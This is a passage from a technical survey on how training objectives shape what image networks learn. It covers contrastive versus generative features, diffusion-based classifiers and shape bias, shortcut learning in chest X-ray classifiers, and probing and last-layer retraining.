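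The contrastive transformers used attention to relate distant parts of a picture, especially in their later layers, and captured overall patterns such as an object's shape. The masked transformers relied more on fine detail and texture, and their early layers played a larger role. Contrastive features made it easier to separate whole images into classes, but they were less varied because attention became nearly the same at every position. A simple combination of the two objectives kept some of the advantages of both. The comparison is good evidence that the two training methods lead to different features, but the loss formula may not explain the whole difference, because contrastive methods usually distort colours heavily and masked methods don't.

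*Learning What's Real* (Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison, because both of its objectives use the same pairs of observations. The study used about 100,000 galaxies that two telescope surveys had both photographed. Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) produces sharper and deeper images, while Legacy covers more of the sky. To separate the properties of the galaxy from the effects of the telescope and the observing conditions, the researchers trained two encoders, one for each.

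Under the generative objective, a decoder is trained to reconstruct an image of a galaxy by combining the representations from two encoders, neither of which receives that image. If the target is the HSC image, for example, the "physics" encoder receives the Legacy image of the same galaxy, and the "instrument" encoder receives HSC images of neighbouring galaxies, which share similar observing conditions.

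The researchers then trained the same encoders with InfoNCE. For the physics encoder, a positive pair was the same galaxy in both surveys. For the instrument encoder, it was a galaxy and its neighbours in one survey. They then used small networks to predict known properties from the frozen representations. The table shows R² values multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

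| Property | Encoder | Generative | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift | Physics | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Mass of the stars | Physics | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Age of the stars | Physics | 22.3 | 16.5 |
| Ellipticity (first component) | Physics | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Metallicity | Physics | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Image depth | Instrument | 75.1 | 85.2 |
| Number of exposures | Instrument | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Dust in the Milky Way | Instrument | 59.1 | 77.0 |
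| Image depth | Physics | 17.0 | −0.8 |
| Redshift | Instrument | 63.4 | 50.4 |

The generative objective did better on six of the seven physical properties, and the two did about equally well on metallicity. The contrastive objective did better on all five instrument properties. It also separated the two kinds of information more cleanly. For example, its physics encoder contained almost no information about image depth, while the generative objective's physics encoder contained some.

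Mercader-Perez and colleagues explain this by what each loss rewards, and dust is their clearest example. Dust in our own galaxy dims and reddens everything in one part of the sky, so it affects both images of a galaxy, but also images of other galaxies in that part of the sky. Encoding dust does little to lower the loss of a contrastive physics encoder, because many galaxies share its effect. It does lower the loss of a contrastive instrument encoder, whose negative pairs come from other parts of the sky. The generative loss doesn't depend on which encoder carries the information, as long as the decoder receives it.

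Generative training also preserved more of the extra detail from the sharper telescope, HSC, than contrastive training did. HSC images predicted stellar mass better than Legacy images by 2.8 points of R² with generative training, but by only 0.5 with contrastive training. Contrastive training rewards the encoder for capturing what the two images have in common, so detail that appears only in the HSC image is of little use. Reconstructions from the contrastive representations had 25.5 per cent more error overall and 43.1 per cent more for HSC images.

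The reconstruction test favours the objective that trained for reconstruction, so the prediction scores are more informative. They suggest a difference of degree. Both physics encoders captured most of the variation in redshift, mass and ellipticity, but little in age or metallicity. The gaps on physical properties were at most six points, whereas those on instrument properties ranged from 10 to 18. Besides the difference in loss, the contrastive encoders saw the target image during training and the generative ones did not. The reported margins of error describe repeated fits of the prediction networks, so they don't show how much the encoders would vary if retrained.

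On ImageNet, the difference looks much larger. Balmaseda and colleagues trained a transformer to generate images by flow matching. This method mixes a photograph x with random noise ε,

x_t = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

and the network tries to recover x from the mixture. A probe on its frozen features identified the ImageNet class only 10.7 per cent of the time. A probe on a transformer trained only with a contrastive loss reached 71.8 per cent. But the researchers probed the generative network after its last layer, where its features should be close to pixels again. They probed the contrastive one at the output of a shallower encoder, on a part of the representation meant to summarise the image. The generative network may have encoded the object's class much better in its middle layers, so the gap of 61 points probably exaggerates the effect of the loss.

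### Training one network for two objectives

If different objectives need different features, training a single network for both might force a compromise. Balmaseda and colleagues looked for a way to avoid one. Their network produces a short summary of the clean image, which the contrastive loss trains, and it uses this summary to help generate the image from noise. They worked out what would happen if the generative loss could also change the summary. It would add a pressure to reduce the quantity

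R = average of [ Var(x | x_t, t, c) / (1 − t)² ]

Here c is the summary, and Var(x | x_t, t, c) is the uncertainty that remains about the clean image once the noisy version and the summary are known. The network could reduce R by storing in c whatever the noise destroys, such as exact colours and positions, and in the extreme case c would encode the whole image. But the contrastive loss rewards a summary that ignores cropping and recolouring. The researchers therefore blocked the generative loss from changing the summary directly, although it could still train the encoder that both tasks shared.

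They also found that the contrastive loss initially had about 40 times as strong an effect on the shared encoder as the generative loss, so they reweighted the losses to balance them. After 200 passes through the data, a probe on the joint network reached 71.3 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 71.8 per cent for the purely contrastive network. On the eight other datasets, the joint network did better, with 79.7 per cent compared with 77.7. On FID, a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), it scored 10.1, compared with 61.2 for the purely generative network.

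Most of this improvement came when the researchers let the generator use the summary and trained another component to produce new summaries. A representation that had learned to ignore much of an image's detail was therefore useful for producing detailed images. This gives defenders of natural abstractions some encouragement, because an abstraction learned for one purpose helped with a very different one. But the two tasks did not use identical features, since recognition used the summary while other parts of the representation kept the spatial detail that generation needs.

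*Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas, 2026) reports a much harsher trade-off, using questionnaire data on 757 preschool children in Cyprus. Teachers answered 139 questions about their own wellbeing and work, and 82 about each child's behaviour. A contrastive network learned to match each teacher's answers about themselves with those about a child in their class. Given a teacher, it ranked the right child among its top ten 56.14 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.3 per cent for random guessing.

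When the researchers then added a second objective, predicting the children's behavioural scores, the success rate fell to 4.36 per cent, but the children's representations formed clearer groups. Their silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart, rose from about 0.08 to between 0.34 and 0.59. Cao and colleagues conclude that the same data contain more than one meaningful structure and that the objective determines which one a network recovers.

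The figures support a weaker conclusion, that the children's representations became more clustered without containing much more usable information about behaviour. The clearer groups differed significantly on two of the three behavioural measures but not on the third. A linear model trained on the new representations still predicted that third measure slightly worse than guessing the average would. The matching score is also hard to interpret, because the researchers apparently tested the network on the same pairs it had trained on. There were only 96 teachers, so about eight children on average shared each set of teacher answers, and the network may mostly have learned which class a child was in.

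Poor balance between the objectives could also explain much of the drop in matching. The contrastive loss started at about 30 and ended at about 13. The combined loss started at about 5,061, so the behavioural part was probably far larger and may have dominated training. The combined network also trained for about 150 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the contrastive network. Balmaseda and colleagues balanced their two losses and lost almost nothing on ImageNet, so the collapse in matching is weak evidence that one network could not have learned both structures.

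## Generative models used as classifiers

Hermann and colleagues had to train new final layers on ImageNet labels to run the cue-conflict test on BigBiGAN. A generative model that accepts class names does not need such layers. An ordinary, or *discriminative*, classifier estimates how probable each label is given the image. A *generative classifier* estimates how probable the image is given each label, and picks the label that makes the image most probable.

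### From image probabilities to labels

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. For an image x and a label y,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

The term p(x) is the same for every label, and so is p(y) if all labels are equally common. The label with the highest p(x | y) then also has the highest p(y | x).

Autoregressive models can calculate p(x | y) directly. They turn an image into a sequence of coded pieces and predict each piece from the label and the earlier pieces, so the image's probability is the product of all these predictions. Diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images, have no such formula. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use the model's error at this task as an approximation:

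1. Mix the image with random noise ε to get x_t = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε. A smaller a means heavier noise.
2. Give the network the noisy image and one class name, and let it estimate the noise.
3. Add up the squared differences between the true and the estimated noise over the whole image.
4. Do the same for every other class name, then repeat everything at many noise levels. The class with the lowest average error wins.

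If E_y is the average error for class y, the estimated probability of that class is exp(−E_y) divided by the sum of exp(−E_k) over all classes k.

Here is an example with made-up errors for a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

| Class name | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise | Average error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 92 | 40 | 12 | 48 | 95.2% |
| Elephant | 90 | 46 | 17 | 51 | 4.7% |
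| Clock | 95 | 52 | 21 | 56 | 0.03% |

"Elephant" has the lowest error in light noise, where the wrinkles are still visible, but "cat" has the lowest average error. The errors differ much more between noise levels than between names, so every name must be tested with the same noise.

The method is slow. Using the image generator Stable Diffusion, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to assign one picture to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even though they dropped unlikely classes early.

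### Shape bias and human errors

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested two text-to-image diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and an autoregressive one, Parti. The 17 test datasets included the cue-conflict images, sketches, silhouettes, and blurred, noisy or rotated pictures. The researchers compared the results with those of 90 people and dozens of discriminative networks.

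They also measured whether models and people make mistakes on the same images. Two observers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these observers agreed on 91 per cent of images, their error consistency would be 0.5.

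| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 datasets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

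All three generative classifiers had about the same shape bias as people, who average 96 per cent. Imagen also made the most human-like errors of any model, though people still agree with one another much more than with Imagen. Accuracy was less closely tied to shape bias. Parti was only two points more accurate than ResNet-50, and ViT-22B was more accurate than any of the generative models. All three generative models did far worse than people at classifying rotated pictures, and they are also poor at generating them on request.

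The method doesn't work with every generator. Muse, which generates images by filling in masked parts, performed at about chance level even on clean photographs. When it couldn't generate the named object, its output stayed close to the original picture, so the wrong names often had the lowest error.

### Captions, noise or the objective

Besides their objective, these models differ from a ResNet-50 in their architectures, their text encoders and their training on captioned images. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models' shape bias cannot be attributed to any single factor. The size of their lead over CLIP also depends on the prompts. When CLIP received the same single prompt as the generative models, its shape bias was 80 per cent, and the generative models led by 12 to 19 points. With CLIP's usual 80 prompts, the lead would have been 35 to 42 points. The CLIP ResNets that Gavrikov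 and colleagues tested show that captions alone are not enough for a strong shape bias.

Noise is a more serious rival explanation. It hides fine surface detail before it hides an object's outline, so a network trained on noisy images may learn to ignore texture whatever its loss function. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, had already suggested that denoising removes the texture bias. Jaini and colleagues tested the idea by training an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet images with diffusion-style noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 57 per cent, and to 78 per cent when the test images were also noisy.

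The architecture, photographs and labels were the same, and there was no generative loss. The network did train for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, but longer training raised shape bias by only seven points in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. Noise can therefore account for much of the shape bias of diffusion classifiers. It can't easily account for Parti's 92 per cent, because Parti predicts pieces of an image in sequence rather than removing noise. But Parti's data and architecture also differed from the ResNet-50's, so its score can't show that the generative objective made the difference.

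Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues removed the difference in training data by comparing a diffusion transformer, DiT, with ResNets and ViTs that were also trained only on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, DiT scored 79.1 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 77.7. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, DiT scored 30.2 per cent, ResNet-101 4.7 and the best ViT 20.8. However, the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, which may favour a very different kind of model. DiT was not unusually robust on two other test sets, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

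Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, extended this comparison to VAR, an autoregressive model that predicts an image from coarse to fine. Their improved version came within one point of DiT's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with 89 times less computation. But on sketches it scored 34.0 per cent, compared with 53.7 for DiT and 45.5 for a ResNet-50. They conclude that DiT's robustness to sketches probably comes from denoising rather than the generative objective.

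That conclusion fits the ResNet-50 experiment, but the comparison doesn't isolate denoising, because DiT and VAR also differ in architecture and image compression. MeanFlow, a relative of flow matching that also learns from noisy images, scored only 3.9 per cent on sketches. It was a poor classifier in general, scoring 50.3 per cent on ordinary photographs, so the sketch result doesn't refute the explanation, but training on noise evidently doesn't guarantee robustness.

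In a smaller experiment in the same study, Chen, Inouye and Gao trained VAR further to raise an image's probability under the right label and lower it under a wrong one, making its objective more discriminative. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 88.3 to 89.7 per cent, while accuracy on sketches fell from 40.4 to 36.0. These changes are consistent with a discriminative objective narrowing the cues a network uses, but the test had only 1,000 sketches, and accuracy on some other sets of altered images rose.

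### Why a generative loss might resist shortcuts

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue that a discriminative loss lets a network rely on shortcuts in a way that a generative loss discourages. If the background correctly predicts the label for most training pictures, a discriminative network can classify those pictures confidently from the background alone. Its loss on them is then close to zero, so training on them does almost nothing to make it learn about the object. A generative loss depends on how well the network predicts everything in the picture, so ignoring the object still raises the loss.

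They measured this pressure in networks trained to recognise toxic online comments. In the discriminative network, the training signal from examples that fitted the shortcut soon fell almost to zero. In the generative network, the signal did not fade, and it was about as strong for examples that fitted the shortcut as for those that didn't.

They then trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on five datasets with known shortcuts or shifts. The hard test in the table is a new hospital for Camelyon17 and the worst-scoring group for the other datasets. In Waterbirds, for example, that group is birds in front of the wrong background. The "best alternative" is the top score among standard training and three discriminative methods meant to counter shortcuts. All figures are percentages.

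| Dataset | Ordinary test, standard | Ordinary test, generative | Hard test, standard | Hard test, best alternative | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type; background) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair; gender) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides; hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images; region and year) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
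| CivilComments (toxic comments; group mentioned) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier had the best score on every hard test, though on CelebA it led by only half a point. On the four image datasets, both kinds of classifier were trained on the same labelled pictures but had different architectures. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 had 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

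The diffusion model also used an image encoder pretrained on other pictures. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with a simple statistical compression fitted to each dataset, the hard-test score rose from 90.8 to 93.8 per cent on Camelyon17 but fell from 79.4 to 61.7 per cent on Waterbirds. The pretrained encoder therefore accounted for between a third and a half of the diffusion model's lead over standard training on Waterbirds. These experiments also can't separate the effect of the generative objective from that of the noise, because only the diffusion models were trained on noisy images.

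Their text experiment avoids both problems. They trained transformers of the same architecture and size on the same CivilComments data, without noise, and changed only what the network had to predict.

| What the network predicts | Ordinary test | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label, after reading the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The words of the comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The words of the comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

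Among the shortcut experiments, this is the only comparison of objectives that holds both data and architecture fixed, and changing the objective has a large effect. The network in the middle row also had to model the whole comment, but it did no better on the worst group than the purely discriminative one. This shows a gap in the argument, because modelling the whole input may lead a network to encode more, but the network can still use a shortcut to answer. In the third network, every word affects the answer because the classifier compares how probable the entire comment is under each label.

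The improvement came with a drop of more than 11 points on the ordinary test. The gap of 26 points on the worst group overstates the advantage over discriminative training in general, since the separate discriminative transformer in the five-dataset comparison reached 53.3 per cent. The result is also about words, so it can't establish how the objective affects a network's use of shape and texture.

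### When the shortcut is the more consistent cue

A generative classifier has no built-in preference for the cue that people intended. Li, Kumar and Pathak show this with artificial data in which the label is +1 or −1. The core cue equals the label plus random variation of standard deviation σ. The shortcut cue is +B or −B and has the same sign as the label 90 per cent of the time. Another 1,024 inputs are pure noise. The generative method, linear discriminant analysis, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. With plenty of data and cues that vary independently within a class, it gives each cue this weight:

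weight = difference between the class averages / variance within a class

When B is 1, the shortcut's class averages are +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36, or 4.4. If σ is 0.15, the core cue's weight is 2 / 0.0225, or 89, and the shortcut hardly matters. If σ is 0.6, the core cue's weight is only 5.6.

In simulations with σ at 0.15, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression, the discriminative method, needed thousands to do the same. With σ at 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard tests. By the same logic, a generative classifier should favour texture when texture varies less within a class than shape.

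### Large backgrounds and small objects

Accounting for the whole image can also be a disadvantage. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The two models share a text encoder, so it can't explain a difference between them, but their training and image networks differ.

In one test, models chose which of two captions correctly described a picture of two to five objects, one of them noticeably larger than the rest. When the wrong caption misnamed the large object, Stable Diffusion chose correctly 95 per cent of the time and OpenCLIP almost always. When it misnamed a small object, Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell to 59 per cent, not far above chance, and OpenCLIP's to 77 per cent. The captions also changed the order of the objects, but an analysis of where the errors fell pointed to size as the main cause.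 The Stable Diffusion classifier adds up its error over the whole picture, so a large object that both captions describe correctly can outweigh a small one that only one caption gets right.

Backgrounds cause the same problem. Fathi and colleagues tested models on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes with backgrounds of conflicting colours or textures. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 91.4 per cent on the originals to 76.8 with conflicting colours and 72.4 with conflicting textures, while OpenCLIP's fell from 97.5 to 92.0 and 90.1. With the background removed, Stable Diffusion scored 81.3 per cent and OpenCLIP 97.1. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, showed similar trends.

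Stable Diffusion was better than OpenCLIP at some things. For example, it was less likely to assign one object's colour to another. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion classifiers could judge the positions of objects but not count them, and that they did worse on images unlike those the model itself generates.

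Stable Diffusion's heavy reliance on backgrounds seems to conflict with the strong result on Waterbirds. One possible reason is that the Waterbirds model trained directly on the two labels, and its examples included some birds in front of the wrong background, so it could learn that either kind of bird can appear against either background. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images, in which objects mostly appear in their usual surroundings, and nobody retrained it for the test. Whether a generative classifier relies on backgrounds may therefore depend on how it was trained.

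## Shortcuts found in trained classifiers, and what those classifiers still encode

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the shortcut themselves. Shortcuts also appear in networks trained on real data for practical tasks, and some of the best-documented cases involve chest X-rays.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs on X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, then tested the CNNs on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports and were positive for pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

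The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Yet it did no worse in Indiana than within either of its own hospitals, where its AUC was 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The 0.931 is misleading because most of the patient pairs used to calculate it compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and a network can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate has an AUC of 0.861.

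Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH X-rays and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai ones. Heat maps of the areas that contributed most to its answers highlighted a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Differences in equipment, image processing or file compression may leave traces across the whole picture.

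The token is therefore evidence about the network that identified hospitals, but the heat maps don't show that the pneumonia network used it. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5 per cent of each group had pneumonia. The table shows the AUC of a network trained on each group.

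| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did equally well at home and in Indiana when the hospital was uninformative, but did better at home and worse in Indiana when the hospital predicted pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns is statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups.

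The architecture and the loss were the same in all five runs, so the experiment shows an effect of the data, not of the objective. Relying on the hospital helped reduce the loss, because the hospital predicted the label in the combined data. It still counts as a shortcut because doctors want the classifier to respond to the patient's lungs.

Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

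Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier for collapsed lungs might learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Doctors everywhere use these tubes, so the classifier could score well even at a new hospital, yet it would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Audits of COVID-19 classifiers

Many early COVID-19 classifiers learned from even more lopsided data, with all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data split this way to find out what the networks learned. They used 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH.

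DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, expecting its positive and negative X-rays to differ less in irrelevant ways. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same dataset. On the other dataset, their AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.76, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

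A drop in performance doesn't show which shortcut a classifier uses, so DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows, image edges and other areas that radiologists don't normally use to diagnose COVID-19. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as they should, but often also changed the markers and borders.

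In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the marker in a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray. The classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the positive X-ray only from almost 100 to about 99 per cent, so the classifier also used other cues. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and very few changed the output as much. The swaps show that the classifier used the marker, which a heat map alone can't establish, but the figures come from a single pair of X-rays.

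Some shortcuts also carried over between datasets. For example, patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in both, so a network could have used it to get some correct answers on the outside data too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the performance. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't measure the share directly.

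In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the architecture had a limited effect, whereas changing and improving the data had a very sizable one. A later audit, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves, using networks to detect particular technical differences, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a detector could separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contained that shortcut. COVIDx, which computer scientists compiled, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither. This method can't show whether a given classifier uses a shortcut, and it can miss shortcuts for which it has no detector.

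Shortcut learning remained a problem after the first wave of COVID-19 classifiers. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names it as a major reason why so few of those classifiers were fit for clinical use, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help. Its pipeline screens large collections of X-rays before training and flags some for a person to check.

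### Does texture mislead classifiers on unedited photographs?

The X-ray cases show that networks can learn irrelevant cues from real data, but those cues were mostly markers, borders and traces of equipment rather than textures. The evidence for texture bias comes largely from artificial images. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) tried to measure how texture affects the classification of ordinary photographs.

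They began with 362,880 synthetic images of 56 textures, such as braided, striped and honeycombed, and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet labels a trained ResNet-50 gave to each. They then calculated how closely each texture was associated with each label:

association = P(label | texture) × (1 − H_texture) × P(texture | label) × (1 − H_label)

The first probability is the share of a texture's images that received the label. The second is the share of images given that label that showed the texture. H is entropy, which is low when a texture's images received few different labels, or when a label went to few textures. The strongest associations included braided with "knot" and waffled with "waffle iron". Others were less obvious, such as polka dots with "strainer" and paisley with "apron".

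More than 25,000 of the texture images received a label with over 96 per cent confidence, although none was meant to show an object. Texture alone can therefore be enough for a confident label. But this doesn't establish that texture causes the mistakes a network makes on photographs, which also contain shapes and backgrounds.

Hoak and colleagues identified the texture in a photograph by comparing the network's probabilities for all 1,000 labels with its typical output for each texture and choosing the closest match. A class's dominant texture was the one they found most often in its photographs. Accuracy was up to 66 points lower on photographs without their class's dominant texture. They then applied the method to ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Over 90 per cent had a texture other than the correct class's dominant one, and Hoak and colleagues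 conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

The method can't support that conclusion, because it infers the texture from the classifier's output. If a network labels a photograph of a lizard "honeycomb", its output will resemble its output for honeycombed textures, so the method will tend to find a honeycombed texture whether or not one is visible. In a collection of misclassified photographs, most of the detected textures wouldn't match the correct class even if texture didn't cause the errors. The accuracy gap has the same weakness.

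Hoak and colleagues checked the method against human judgement. Ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for each photograph they saw, and agreed with the method 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But the photographs came from the ImageNet test collection, most of which a ResNet-50 classifies correctly, so the check doesn't show that the method works on photographs the network misclassifies. The check would be more convincing if people who didn't know the network's answers labelled the textures in those photographs. Texture probably does mislead classifiers on some unedited photographs, though how often is still unknown. The researchers show several unrelated objects with similar surface patterns that a ResNet-50 called honeycombs.

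### What probes can read from the inner layers

All these cases concern the cues that affect a network's output. To find out what else a network encodes, Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet photographs. One probe predicted the shape category of each cue-conflict image, and another predicted the texture category. The test images were made from object photographs and texture pictures not used to train the probes. With 16 categories, chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent.

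| Layer | Shape decoded | Texture decoded |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before the final pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% |

The probes decoded shape more accurately than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers, although the network's classifications favoured texture. The ResNet-50's output matched the shape on only 15.7 per cent of the cue-conflict images, but a probe identified the shape from the network's activity 66.2 per cent of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only the probe was trained on cue-conflict images. Still, the network evidently encoded much more about shape than its classifications reflected.

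Shape became harder to decode through AlexNet's final, fully connected layers, and in ResNet-50 after pooling, which averages each feature over the whole picture. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. The drop after pooling partly supports Kayyam's argument that pooling discards the spatial relations that make up a shape, but a good deal of shape information survives the convolutions before it.

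A linear probe can pick out a weak pattern and ignore everything else, so a property can score highly without being prominent in the representation. Hermann and colleagues also ran a test more sensitive to prominence. For each cue-conflict image, they found the five others that the network represented most similarly. In a supervised ResNet-50, these neighbours matched the image's texture alone in 60.5 per cent of cases and its shape alone in 4.3 per cent. For BigBiGAN, the generative method, the figures were 34.9 and 15.9 per cent. The probe results came from a different version of ResNet-50 and an earlier layer, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The neighbour results suggest that shape can be present in a representation while texture accounts for most of the similarities within it.

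BigBiGAN and the supervised network differed in other parts of their training besides the objective, so the difference between them doesn't show that the objective determines how prominent shape becomes. The same limitation applies to Hermann and colleagues' comparison of the networks' shape bias.

A high probe score also doesn't show that the network uses the property. In the planted-cue experiments, probes could read colour and shape from untrained networks. The cue-conflict images may be unusually easy for probes, since the style transfer that produced them relied on the features of another ImageNet-trained CNN. To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to change the property and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

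### Retraining only the last layer

If a network encodes the intended cue but gives it too little weight, changing the weights in its last layer might be enough to fix its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their test cases was Waterbirds, in which 95 per cent of the training pictures show a bird in front of the matching background. The method has four steps:

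1. Train the network on all the training pictures in the usual way.
2. Throw away its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a smaller set of pictures with equal numbers of land birds on land, land birds on water, water birds on land and water birds on water.
4. Train a new last layer on the frozen network's features for these pictures.

In the balanced set, the background doesn't predict the kind of bird, so relying on it no longer lowers the loss. The features stay the same, and only the last layer's weights on them change. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from about 75 to 93 per cent, while average accuracy fell from about 98 to 94 per cent. The original network must therefore have encoded the birds well enough to classify most of them correctly on either background. Kirichenko and colleagues also used last-layer retraining to reduce the reliance of ImageNet networks on backgrounds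 and texture.

The new data are essential. When Hermann and colleagues kept a supervised AlexNet's earlier features and retrained its final layers on the same ImageNet photographs and labels, its shape bias fell only from 30.6 to 29.9 per cent.

The Waterbirds result shows that a network's mistakes are a poor guide to the features it has learned. The result fits the weak natural abstraction hypothesis, since a network can keep a feature that its current task rewards only slightly. It is also compatible with weak purpose-relativity, because someone had to decide that the background was irrelevant and choose the pictures accordingly.

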